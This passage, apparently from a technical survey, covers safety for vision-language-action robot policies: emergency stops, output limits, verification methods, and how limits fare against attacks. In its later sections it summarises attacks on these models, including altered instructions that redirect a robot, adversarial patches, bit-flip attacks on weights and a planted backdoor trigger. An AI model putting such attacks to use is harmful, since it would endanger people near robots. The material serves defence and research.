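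Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, replace the costly derivative with a simpler correction that resembles a barrier condition. In an idealised continuous sampler, the weighted mismatch $E$ shrinks at least as fast as

$$E(t) \le E(0)\,(1-t)^{\alpha}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 during sampling. They state that this is not a formal guarantee that the chunk stays within a limit. On simulated tasks with fast-moving objects, success without any matching fell from 91.5% to 49.0% as the delay grew from zero to four steps. At four steps, real-time chunking reached 61.4% and their method 68.3%.

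Committed commands are a safety risk because the policy can't change them in response to a new image. At 50 commands a second, six of them last 0.12 seconds, and the 16 in the slowest test last 0.32 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 19 cm in the first case and 51 cm in the second. Zeng and colleagues point out that tying new commands to old ones also makes the policy less reactive after the committed commands have run. A safety filter therefore has to be able to overrule the committed commands. When it does overrule them, it should also put the corrected commands into $Y$, or the policy will plan from a position the robot never reached.

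### Can an operator force a stop?

An operator could also fill part of the target $Y$ with commands that don't come from the old chunk, for instance to slow the arm over the next ten steps, and let the policy plan the rest of the movement. This limited form of forcing works best when the policy's plan for the rest is still useful.

A full stop is different because it leaves the policy nothing to decide. The operator could put "hold still" in every position of $Y$ with a weight of 1, but the software would then wait a tenth of a second or more for the policy to approximate commands that the software could have sent directly.

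Switching off the policy isn't enough to stop the robot, because the controller may still have up to a second of commands left from a 50-command chunk. The stop also has to delete those commands. The command for holding still depends on the action representation. With absolute joint commands, it repeats the current angles. With increments, it specifies zero movement, which may not be zero in the policy's rescaled units. With torque commands, zero torque could let the arm fall.

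A policy can learn to stop, but not reliably. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that had been trained with other researchers' methods not to do a particular task. When these policies took over from the original policy partway through the task, several finished it anyway. On a stove task, some switched the stove on in every such run. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

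Their remedy is to train the policy on the prohibited task with new target chunks in which the arm stays still and the gripper keeps its current command. In simulation, this cut completion of that task after a takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, and the robot dropped nothing. Success on permitted tasks was still 97% and 93% in the two task groups for which they report it. This is useful for a robot that should never do a certain task, but a 1.3% failure rate would be unacceptable for a stop button. Adding a prohibition also requires training, so an operator can't do it while the robot is moving.

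Other systems put the stop outside the acting policy. In *VITA-E* (2025), a second model monitors for user requests while the first one acts. If a user asks the robot to stop, the second model outputs a halt token, which interrupts the first model and sends the robot a halt command. This depends on a neural network interpreting the request correctly. *HazardArena* (2026) uses a wrapper that replaces the policy's command with a hold. The wrapper's judge reassesses the situation only about every 20 control steps, and the wrapper intervenes mainly before the robot commits to the hazardous action, because intervening later can be physically unstable.

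Safety filters also need to be able to stop the robot when no safe correction exists. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) triggers an emergency stop in that case. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* executes the policy's original command instead, so it gives no protection in the situations where correction is hardest.

The decision to stop, and the means of enforcing it, should therefore be separate from the policy. The policy could still help with how the robot stops, for example by setting down a full cup first, if a separate timer forces a stop when this takes too long. Near people, however, any delay increases the distance the robot has to keep. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6, every extra tenth of a second before braking adds 26 cm to that distance.

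## Can it be proved which actions a policy will output?

People who call a robot policy "verified" may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different proof.

| Claim | Example | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | No command ever exceeds 25 mm per step | The rule and the code that enforces it |
| Input range | If the camera shifts by up to 1 degree, no command changes by more than 3 mm | The network's weights |
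| Safe motion | The arm never touches the fence | Also the camera, the controller and the robot's surroundings |

A mask, a clip or a projection guarantees by construction that a policy's actions stay within a fixed limit. The constrained samplers described earlier also guarantee this, provided that their solver finds a permitted point. These guarantees do not depend on the network's weights, so they still hold after fine-tuning. However, they do not ensure that the policy chooses the right action within the limit, and it could still move 25 mm towards a person when it should back away.

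An input-range proof is more informative because it links the command to the situation. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes the task as a search for an input within the range that produces a forbidden output. If no such input exists, the claim holds. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

### Following a set of inputs through a network

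Testing can't prove which actions a policy will output, because the input range contains infinitely many inputs. Reachability analysis instead passes the whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and computes a set that contains every possible output. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) describes its method as sound but incomplete. This means that no output can lie outside the computed set, but the set may include values that the network never outputs.

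A common way to describe such sets is the zonotope, which has the same form as the generator mask from earlier:

$$\mathcal Z = \{\,c + G\beta \;:\; \beta \in [-1,1]^p\,\}$$

Suppose a tiny policy receives two features, and a camera shift can change each by up to 0.5, so that $z_1 = 1 + 0.5\beta_1$ and $z_2 = 0.5\beta_2$. An affine layer, which computes weighted sums and adds constants, outputs $y_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $y_2 = z_1 - z_2 - 1$. Substituting the features gives

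$$y_1 = 1 + 0.5\beta_1 + 0.5\beta_2, \qquad y_2 = 0.5\beta_1 - 0.5\beta_2$$

This step is exact. $y_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $y_2$ between −1 and 1.

Next comes a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves $y_1$ unchanged, but $y_2$ can have either sign, so the exact result is no longer a zonotope. For a value between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the usual remedy is to multiply by $\lambda = u/(u-l)$, add $\mu = -ul/(2(u-l))$, and add a new coefficient of size $\mu$ to cover the error. Here $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.25$, so

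$$\hat y_2 = 0.25 + 0.25\beta_1 - 0.25\beta_2 + 0.25\beta_3$$

This enclosure runs from −0.5 to 1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

If the policy's command is $y_1 - \hat y_2$ in centimetres, the result is $0.75 + 0.25\beta_1 + 0.75\beta_2 - 0.25\beta_3$, which lies between −0.5 and 2. The true range is 0 to 2, so the policy never commands a backward step, but the calculation can only prove that it never commands one of more than half a centimetre. Treating $y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ as unrelated intervals would give an even looser lower bound of −1, even with the exact ReLU range of 0 to 1, because the calculation wouldn't account for both numbers depending on the same features.

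### Why the bounds loosen in a large policy

Every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds an error like $\beta_3$, and later layers can magnify it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, and that transformers and diffusion policies are still hard to verify.

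Images make the problem worse. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed controllers with about 37,000 parameters that receive small greyscale images, and found that the vision part caused most of the looseness in the computed bounds. For a simulated braking car, the fastest of four methods took 0.13 seconds per set of starting states and left the car's safety margin uncertain by 1.96 metres. The tightest method reduced this uncertainty to 0.21 metres but took two and a half minutes. π0.7 has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as these controllers.

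A flow-matching head adds another difficulty because it applies its network repeatedly. Each Euler step uses the sample $x$ twice, once by itself and once as the input to the velocity network. If the velocity is $-x$ and the head takes five steps of size one fifth, the exact set shrinks to 33% of its original width. If a verifier treats the sample and its velocity as unrelated, the computed set grows to 249%. Keeping the shared coefficients, as zonotopes allow, avoids this error, but the ReLU errors still pass through the network again at every step. The random starting noise is also unbounded, so a proof has to fix or limit it.

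In the limit of infinitely small steps, a flow-matching head is a neural ordinary differential equation, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built a verifier for such equations. Better tools may not be enough, however. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows how hard it is to determine whether the discretised path enters a given region, even for a class of these equations with only five dimensions. The problem is NP-complete if the number of steps is small relative to the problem's size, and undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. Robot policies take perhaps five or ten steps, so only the NP-completeness result applies to them. Both results describe the worst case, so networks trained to be easy to verify may avoid this difficulty.

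### A measured radius for camera shifts

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced such a method, which computes the enclosure of the network's outputs during training and adjusts the weights to shrink it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a robot policy in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. They wanted to know how much a small camera shift can change the policy's commands, since camera mounts on real robots move and warm up.

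They left the large image network out of the set calculation. Two camera images pass through ResNet18, a standard image network with frozen weights, and a linear map compresses its 1,024 features to 32 numbers. A small flow policy combines these with the robot's measured state and a code for the task, and outputs ten commands of seven numbers each. Its flow starts from the encoded observation instead of random noise and takes only one Euler step. They also replaced smooth activation functions with ReLUs, which cause no error when the sign of their input is certain.

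To choose the set of inputs, they shifted one camera in simulation by up to 1 degree about each axis and 1 mm along each axis. At the 95% level, none of the 32 numbers changed by more than 0.24 in standardised units. Training then passes a box of ±0.24 around the 32 numbers through the small policy and penalises the relative width $\bar\rho$ of the resulting enclosure when it exceeds a target:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,[\bar\rho - r_{\text{target}}]_+$$

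The weight $\lambda$ rises while the enclosure is too wide and falls when it is narrower than the target.

The main guarantee comes from conformal calibration, which relies on sampling. For each of 200 starting situations, the software drew one random camera pose and recorded the largest change in any command across 16 states. It used the 199th smallest of these 200 values as the radius. If a new situation and pose come from the same distribution, their value is equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks, so it has at least a 99% chance of falling within the radius.

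The table gives the radius for one LIBERO task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, with three training runs per method.

| Training | Median | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based training | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 |
| Training against the worst change an attack finds | 0.138 | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.114 |
| Imitation only | 0.191 | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 |
| Penalty for different commands in shifted views | 0.201 | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 |

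In 100 further situations, 99% to 100% of the values stayed within the radius. The policies with set-based training still completed the task in at least 86% of new trials, while one policy trained against attacks fell below the required 85%. If commands range from −1 to 1, a radius of 0.111 is about 6% of the full range. With AEGIS's conversion, it is about 2 cm per second along one axis.

This guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the disturbance that Huang and colleagues sampled. One situation in a hundred may exceed the radius by any amount. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger shift, different lighting or an attacker who chooses the worst pose. The 16 states came from undisturbed runs of two reference policies, so the radius doesn't account for unfamiliar states that a robot with a shifted camera might drift into. The radius also excludes the gripper command and limits only the change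 from the policy's ordinary command, which may itself be dangerous.

The zonotope gives a non-probabilistic guarantee for every input in the ±0.24 box, but a much weaker one. Its half-width was 1.7 to 3.3 units, a large improvement on the 171 to 693 units left by the other training methods, but still about 16 times the largest change found by attacks. Clipping commands to the range from −1 to 1 would give a tighter limit.

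The compression to 32 numbers was essential. When the team applied set-based training directly to the 1,024 features, the best policy succeeded in only about half of its trials. Across ten tasks, set-based training typically halved the radius, but only three of the ten policies reached 85% success, and success on one task fell from 60% to 30%. A small radius has little value when a policy often fails, because a policy that always outputs the same command has a radius of zero.

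### When the policy has only a few actions

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, proving that it obeys a rule over a range of inputs is a classification problem. The verifier only has to compare scores to check that a permitted action scores highest for every input in the range. When the policy outputs a continuous command, the verifier has to bound every number in the command and then check whether every command within those bounds is permitted.

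Corsi and colleagues take advantage of this in FEARL, which splits the policy into two networks. A large one, such as SmolVLA, processes the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small one, with two layers of 32 units, combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors and chooses the action. In an indoor driving task, the small network received 11 laser distances and chose between turning left, turning right and going forward. The verifier analyses only the small network, but it considers every list that the large one could output. A certified region is therefore safe even if the large network misinterprets the image.

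With SmolVLA, the verifier certified 91.2% of the small network's input space in 45 minutes. The method relies partly on sampling, and its target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. While the robot drives, a filter replaces unsafe actions in the uncertified region. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with violations from 2.7% to zero. Although it changed only 1.1% of actions, task success fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

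A physical robot with a similar policy finished 61% of its 18 runs whether or not the filter was on. It collided in 28% of runs with the filter off and in none with it on. FEARL handles only rules about quantities that the simple sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a glass should not stand near the edge of a table, which can't be checked from laser distances alone.

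### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing works without analysing the network. The software makes many copies of the camera image, adds random noise to each, runs the policy on all of them and executes the most frequent action. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend the method to generative models, including VLAs with discrete actions such as "gripper open". If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning action has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, no change to the image smaller than

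$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can produce a different winner. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $R$ is the Euclidean length of the change over all pixel values.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.25. If 10,000 noisy copies all lead to the same action, $p$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is 0.80. If only 100 copies are used and all agree, $R$ is 0.38. Turning one white pixel black changes its three colour values by 1 each, which is a distance of 1.73, so neither radius covers even a one-pixel sticker. The certificate is useful against faint changes spread over the whole image.

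Standard certificates need 10,000 to 100,000 copies of the input. Seferis and colleagues show that a hundredth or a thousandth as many can be enough with little loss, though they tested vision-language models against jailbreaks and did not test robots. If each prediction takes 0.1 seconds, even 100 copies take ten seconds unless the hardware processes them together.

Voting fails if there are too many possible actions. With $256^7$ commands, noisy copies might rarely yield exactly the same command, even if the differences are smaller than a millimetre. Software could label each command "permitted" or "forbidden" and take a vote on the labels, but the vote would then certify only the winning label, not the particular command that the robot executes.

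For continuous outputs, *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) replaces the majority with the median. If an attacker changes the image by at most $\delta$, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy predictions, $\Phi(-\delta/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\delta/\sigma)$. For $\delta = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The paper's network predicts properties of a vehicle's dynamics, and a controller that tolerates errors in these predictions extends the guarantee to the vehicle's behaviour.

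The median works less well if a policy has learned two routes. Suppose 60% of the noisy predictions pass a vase on the left and 40% on the right. The median is on the left, but the 84th percentile is on the right, so the certified interval includes the vase. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead certifies the expected total reward of a run, which can stay high even if a single action is dangerous.

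### CertVLA: continuous actions and stickers

A sticker attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies continuous action chunks against any attack confined to one square region of limited size in each camera image, whatever the region's content and position.

The software has a fixed set of blank squares, placed so that at least one of them covers the attacker's sticker wherever it is. It blanks out one square and computes a chunk, called the anchor. Keeping that square blank, it then blanks out each possible second square in turn and computes a chunk for each pair. If the anchor is close to all of these chunks, the robot executes the anchor. One of the second squares must have covered the sticker, so the anchor is close to a chunk that the attacker couldn't influence.

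Similar defences for image classifiers require every prediction to have the same label. Two continuous chunks are almost never identical, so Lu and colleagues had to define how close they must be. For every pair of squares, they measured how much the chunks differ on ordinary images, and they set a tolerance at which at least half of unattacked episodes should pass. Requiring more unattacked episodes to pass would need a looser tolerance, which would weaken the certificate.

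In the table, "certified" means the robot finished the task and every chunk passed the check. The figures are averages over four LIBERO suites.

| Policy | Action head | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on blanked images | Tokens | 94% | 83% | 70% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 94% | 94% | 78% | 77% |
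| π0 | Flow matching | 84% | 62% | 84% | 63% |
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 91% | 77% | 95% | 89% |

The regression policy passed the check in almost every successful run. Flow-matching policies start from random noise, so their chunks may differ even for the same image, which could explain part of their larger gap. But the type of head doesn't determine the ranking, because π0.5, a flow-matching policy, had the highest certified rate for textures. On a real arm, a patch reduced π0.5's successes from nine runs in ten to four. The defence raised them to six, of which three were certified.

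The certificate limits the average difference between two chunks, not the largest. If the robot executes ten commands of seven numbers each, an average difference of 2% of the range would allow one number to be wrong by its full range. The attack-free chunk also comes from an image with up to two squares blanked out, so it may be a poor action to begin with. Lu and colleagues state that certified consistency implies task success only if every run that stays this close to attack-free chunks succeeds.

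The method is also slow. With 64 squares, one of the settings they tested, even the best case takes 66 predictions per chunk.

### From commands to motion

A proof of safe motion must cover the whole loop, in which each command moves the robot and each movement changes the next camera image. No formula gives the image for every position of the robot, so Geng and colleagues trained a second network to generate the images. They then analysed the loop formed by this network, the controller and known equations of motion.

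One task was to keep a pole balanced on a cart within 12 degrees of vertical for 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. After about 13 minutes of computation, the verifier had determined, for 92% of the starting states, whether the pole would stay within that limit. The proof applies to the generated images. For the braking car, the paths with generated and real images differed on average by 4.5% of each state variable's range, so extending the proof to the real car would require a reliable bound on this error. A proof for an arm that handles a plastic bag would also require equations for the bag.

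Römer and colleagues avoid analysing the network, since PACS checks each planned path against reachable sets while the robot is moving.

### Which representation is easiest to verify?

The action representation makes little difference to proving that a policy's outputs stay within a fixed limit, because the proof covers only the rule and the code that enforces it. Bins have a slight advantage, at least for simple limits, because masking out the forbidden bins needs no solver that could fail.

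The easiest policy to verify over a range of inputs is a small network that chooses one of a few actions in a single step. Most token-based VLAs choose seven tokens, one after another, for each command. If a range of images leaves three possible bins for each token, a verifier may have to follow 2,187 branches for one command, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the chunk. For continuous commands, a small regression head is probably the easiest to verify, because it has no branches, random noise or repeated steps. The flow policy that Huang and colleagues verified has none of these either, so it is closer to a regression head than to the head in π0.7.

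Proving that a robot will move safely also requires modeling its camera and physical surroundings, which are harder to model than any action head. Discrete commands help with a driving robot, but a gripper's effect on an object is hard to predict even if its commands are tokens. At present, checking each planned path against a dynamics model is more practical than proving that a large policy will always plan a safe path.

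## Can an attacker force a motion despite the output limits?

A limit enforced outside the model works against an attacker just as it works against an ordinary mistake. Software that clips every step to 25 mm will shorten a longer step whether it came from poor training, a misleading sticker or a tampered instruction. But the attacker can still cause any motion the limit allows. At ten steps a second, an attacker who controls the policy can move the gripper to any chosen point within half a metre in two seconds.

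Limits that depend on the scene are weaker. A filter that keeps the gripper 10 cm from a glass needs the glass's position, which usually comes from a camera. If an attack shifts the detected position by 30 cm, the filter keeps the gripper away from an empty patch of table and lets it hit the glass.

Researchers have tested attacks on robot policies through the instruction, the camera image and the memory that stores the network's weights.

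### A slightly altered instruction

In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small change to the instruction can make a robot do a different task. The altered text still had to read like the original command and could not mention the attacker's goal. In one example, a robot that should put a bowl on the stove puts it on a plate instead. An attack counted as a success only if the robot completed the attacker's task and left the original one undone.

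The success rate was above 90% on seven of the nine policy architectures tested. The nine included policies that output discrete tokens, flow-matching and diffusion heads, continuous chunks, and commands written as text, so the weakness isn't specific to one kind of head. The attackers could try out instructions on the policy beforehand, which is easiest with an openly released model.

Output limits are little help here because the robot makes only ordinary movements. A speed limit, a fence and a collision filter would all allow it to put a bowl on a plate. The defence has to act on the text. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that cleaning up the surface of the text was not enough, and that robust protection required normalising the whole command. A robot with a fixed list of jobs could do this by matching each instruction to the list and giving the policy only the stored wording.

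### Image patches against token policies

An adversarial patch is a small pattern, such as a sticker, that changes a network's output when it appears in the camera image. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024; published at ICCV 2025) reports that patches used against OpenVLA raised failure rates by up to 100% in simulation and 43% on real robots.

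OpenVLA's bins limit what a patch can do, because no image can make the policy output a value outside their range. One of the attacks targets the commands at the ends of that range, which are the furthest from the correct ones. With the bins from the earlier speed-limit example (±50 mm per axis, ten times a second), the largest step an attacker could force is 87 mm, along a diagonal, or 0.87 metres per second. The 25 mm mask would cut this to 0.25 metres per second even if the attacker completely controlled the token scores.

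Another of the attacks tries to make the policy output a command that the attacker chooses. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) included it as a baseline, with patches made using OpenVLA's own weights. The patches cut success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 6.9%. With a patch of random noise, success was 71.7%, so the damage comes mainly from the pattern rather than from blocking the view. These figures don't show how often the robot made the chosen movement.

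Lu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a patch made with one policy also works on policies the attacker can't inspect. They made their patch with OpenVLA and tried it on three other policies in simulation.

| Policy under attack | Action head | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | Regression | 98% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task suite | Regression | 97% | 44% |
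| π0 | Flow matching | 92% | 86% |

OpenVLA-OFT builds on OpenVLA but predicts actions by regression instead of as tokens. The patch still nearly disabled one version of it, so changing only the action head offers little protection. π0 lost only 6 points, but its backbone and training data also differ from OpenVLA's, so the result can't be attributed to flow matching.

Larger patches did more damage. In a harder version of the test on the middle row's models, success fell from 80% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 21% with one covering 10%. This matters for certified defences such as CertVLA, whose guarantee applies only up to an assumed patch size.

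### The apparent robustness of flow matching

Flow-matching policies at first looked harder to disrupt. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared policies under 17 kinds of disturbance, including camera noise, reworded instructions and pushes against the arm. On average, π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9 percentage points and π0-FAST by 5.1. The comparison with π0-FAST is more informative because it shares a backbone with π0, and Guo and colleagues took the result as a sign that the flow head has an advantage.

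Five points is a modest difference, though, and most of these disturbances were random or generic rather than optimised to defeat a particular policy. Differences in training may also explain much of the gap to OpenVLA. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another robustness study, found both π0 and π0-FAST relatively robust and linked this to their diverse training.

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) then tested π0 and π0.5 with a patch designed for flow matching and called the reported robustness "largely illusory". Earlier attacks had targeted the finished command or the image features, not the steps by which a flow-matching head builds a command. The table gives the share of tasks that the policy could do without a patch but failed with one.

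| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 4% | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 13% | 31% |
| An attack on image features | 25% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

For π0, the DRIFT patch covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image. π0.5 was somewhat more robust and needed a patch with four times the area.

These experiments used simulation, and the attackers had full access to the policy's weights. A patch made for one model worked much less well on the other. A patch made for π0.5 caused 25% of tasks to fail on π0, and one made for π0 caused 9% to fail on π0.5. Keeping the weights private would therefore make this attack harder. But many developers fine-tune openly released models, and the OpenVLA-OFT results show that a patch made with the public version can work on models fine-tuned from it.

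The finding shows that a policy can look robust simply because nobody has yet designed an attack for its kind of action head. It isn't evidence that flow matching is weaker than tokens, since attacks can make both kinds of policy fail almost every time.

### Altered bits in memory

An attacker may also be able to change the policy itself. Robots often store a network's weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, and another program on the same computer can sometimes cause faults that flip individual bits. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many well-chosen bits an attacker would have to flip to make the policy fail every test run on LIBERO.

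| Policy | Action head | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 1 |
| OpenVLA | Tokens | 1 to 5, depending on the task suite |
| π0 | Flow matching | About 100 |
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 300 |

Random faults are far less dangerous. The token policy still succeeded in 80% of runs with 300 random bits flipped, compared with 88% normally.

Gao and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They changed the weights in software to imitate 100 flipped bits. The arm succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts, compared with 14 of 20 with unaltered weights and 16 of 20 with the same number of random changes.

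The policies being compared differ in more than their heads. The OpenVLA policies have about 7 billion parameters and the flow policies about 3.3 billion, and their training and chunk lengths also differ. It is also unclear whether a flow head dampens the faults. With three bits flipped, the average change in the command was 62% of its usual size for the token policy and 57% for π0. The token policy failed every run at that level, whereas π0 kept about half its normal success rate even with 30 bits flipped. Some of π0's resistance may therefore come from how well it recovers from bad commands. Gao and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't isolate the head's contribution.

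The number of bits also depends on the attack. An earlier version needed about 1,000 flips to stop π0 and the final one about 100, so a better attack might need even fewer. For now, though, the difference between policies matters in practice. Gao and colleagues cite a hardware demonstration that produced eight flips, which would be enough for the first two policies in the table if they were the right bits. They don't claim that anyone could produce the 100 to 300 needed for the others.

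Protecting a small part of the weights can help. For one of the easily broken policies, guarding the most sensitive 3.1% kept success at 60% after 100 bit flips, even though the attacker could choose new bits elsewhere. Guarding 14% of π0's action expert didn't work, because the attacker found other bits to flip. Error-correcting memory covers all the weights and requires roughly 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

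An attacker with access to training doesn't need memory faults. Tae and Lee describe an earlier attack, FlowHijack, that plants a hidden trigger in a flow-matching policy. When the trigger appears, the policy steers the robot towards a behaviour the attacker chose. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned policy from a stranger faces this risk. A limit outside the network would still apply to such a policy's outputs.

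### A failed task is not a forbidden motion

Most of these results measure how often the robot failed its task, which reveals little about whether it did anything forbidden. Tae and Lee looked in detail at five runs with their patch. The robot closed its gripper after about 4 steps instead of 46, then moved around, and its closest approach to the object averaged 19 cm. The runs failed completely, but a closed, empty gripper moving through free space may not break any rule.

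A small error in a policy's commands can make a task fail. When Guo and colleagues added a constant offset of about 1.5% of the range to every number in π0's commands, success fell from 96% to 23%. No workable limit on commands could exclude an error that small, so output limits cannot protect against sabotage, whichever head the policy has.

Small changes can also add up to a large displacement. Puthumanaillam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a robot ends up from a reference trajectory after $K$ steps:

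$$d_K \le L\,\big(\epsilon_{K-1} + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \alpha^2\,\epsilon_{K-3} + \dots + \alpha^{K-1}\,\epsilon_0\big)$$

Here $d_K$ is that distance, $\epsilon_k$ is the difference between the actual command and the reference command at step $k$, $L$ is how strongly a command affects the next state, and $\alpha$ is how much a deviation can grow in one step. They use the attacker's intended behaviour as the reference. The same inequality holds if the reference is what the policy would have done without the attack, provided the policy responds smoothly to changes in the robot's state.

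Suppose a certified defence guarantees that an attack can't change any command by more than 2 mm. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the gripper could be 20 cm off course after 100 steps. With $\alpha = 1.05$, the bound on this error is more than 5 metres, which is too loose to be useful for a robot arm. A limit on position, such as a fence, caps the total displacement directly.

In some experiments, attackers have chosen what the robot does, as with the redirected bowl. Another example is *TRAP*, which attacks policies that reason in intermediate steps before they act. A patch steered three such policies towards behaviours the attacker had chosen, and the researchers also tried a paper version of the patch in the real world.

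Gao and colleagues come closest to measuring dangerous commands. They ran the altered token policy on recorded observations, without moving a robot. Flipping three bits reversed the gripper command in 99% of steps and left the arm's movement almost unchanged. A robot carrying a glass would drop it, and a speed limit on the arm would not prevent that. With 30 bits flipped, 60% of commands were outside the policy's normal range and 41% reversed the direction of movement. Even these commands stayed within the range of the bins. A flow-matching head would need a separate clipping step for the same protection.

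### Which limits survive an attack?

No action representation has proved generally hard for an attacker to force into a motion. Altered instructions worked on most kinds of action head, and patches designed for the policy under attack defeated both token and flow-matching policies. Bit-flip attacks have so far had to flip many more bits to defeat flow-matching policies, but this advantage applies to one type of attack and may not be due to the action head. Tokens make it easy to cap the size of a command, and clipping does the same for continuous numbers.

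The location of the limit matters more. The table compares four kinds of limit, assuming that each works correctly when nobody is attacking it.

| The attacker can change | Fixed mask on tokens | Clip in physical units | Camera-based filter | Speed or torque limit in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Holds | Holds | Can fail if it uses the instruction | Holds |
| The camera image | Holds | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
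| The policy's weights | Holds | Holds | Holds if it doesn't share them | Holds |
| The rescaling constants | Can fail | Holds | Holds if it checks physical units | Holds |
| Any software on the main computer | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if that computer can't change its settings |

An altered instruction can affect safety mechanisms as well as the policy. AEGIS, for example, uses the instruction to decide which object to avoid, so misleading text could make it protect the wrong one. A system that translates instructions into formal rules has the same weakness if the safety rule comes from the same text as the task. Engineers should write permanent safety rules separately, where people who give the robot instructions can't change them.

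An attacker can get around a mask by changing the rescaling constants, because the mask acts before the software converts bins into millimetres or radians. If the attacker doubles the constants, a token that used to mean 25 mm means 50 mm, and the mask still permits it. A clip applied after the conversion would prevent this. A fixed clip also needs no information about the scene, whereas a position limit on relative commands needs a trustworthy measurement of the arm's position.

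Corrupted perception can make a filter too strict as well as too lenient. An attacker who makes the perception system detect obstacles everywhere can stop the robot whenever they like. Stopping is usually safer than a collision, but not if the robot is holding something heavy above a person.

Limits that protect people must use information about the scene, because the robot has to detect where the people are. The sensors for those limits should therefore be separate from the policy's cameras. If a safety-rated laser scanner triggers the stop, a sticker that fools the policy's image network has no effect on the scanner, so the attacker would also need a different attack on the scanner.

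## What harm is possible when every command is permitted?

A robot can obey every limit on its commands and still do damage, because the damage often depends on things the command doesn't contain. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 24 policies on two simulated benchmarks and scored the recordings against up to eight rules per task on what happened to the robot and the objects. For example, no contact may exceed 200 newtons, no unrelated object may move by more than 5 mm, and a held object may not tilt by more than 15 degrees while being carried. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. On the kitchen benchmark, 38% to 56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one.

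Some of these rules are strict (nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as a violation), and the scenes contained no people. But more capable policies weren't reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7's completion rate on tabletop tasks was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but 72.0% of its runs were free of violations, compared with 77.4% of OpenVLA's.

### Wrong actions that look normal

Many deployments check a policy's commands against speed limits. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether violations of such limits predict that a run will fail. The paper's tool, SafeContract, sits between the policy and the motors. It clips each number in a command to a range, limits how much that number can change from one command to the next, and records every violation. The tool can derive its limits from demonstrations, for instance by setting each joint's speed limit so that 99% of the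 recorded changes fall below it.

He ran three policies in simulation for 450 episodes without the limits and 450 with them. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, which picks its movements from a learned list of codes, each pushed a block to a target on a flat surface. ACT passed a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total.

The table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for three warning signs. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the sign separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

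| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
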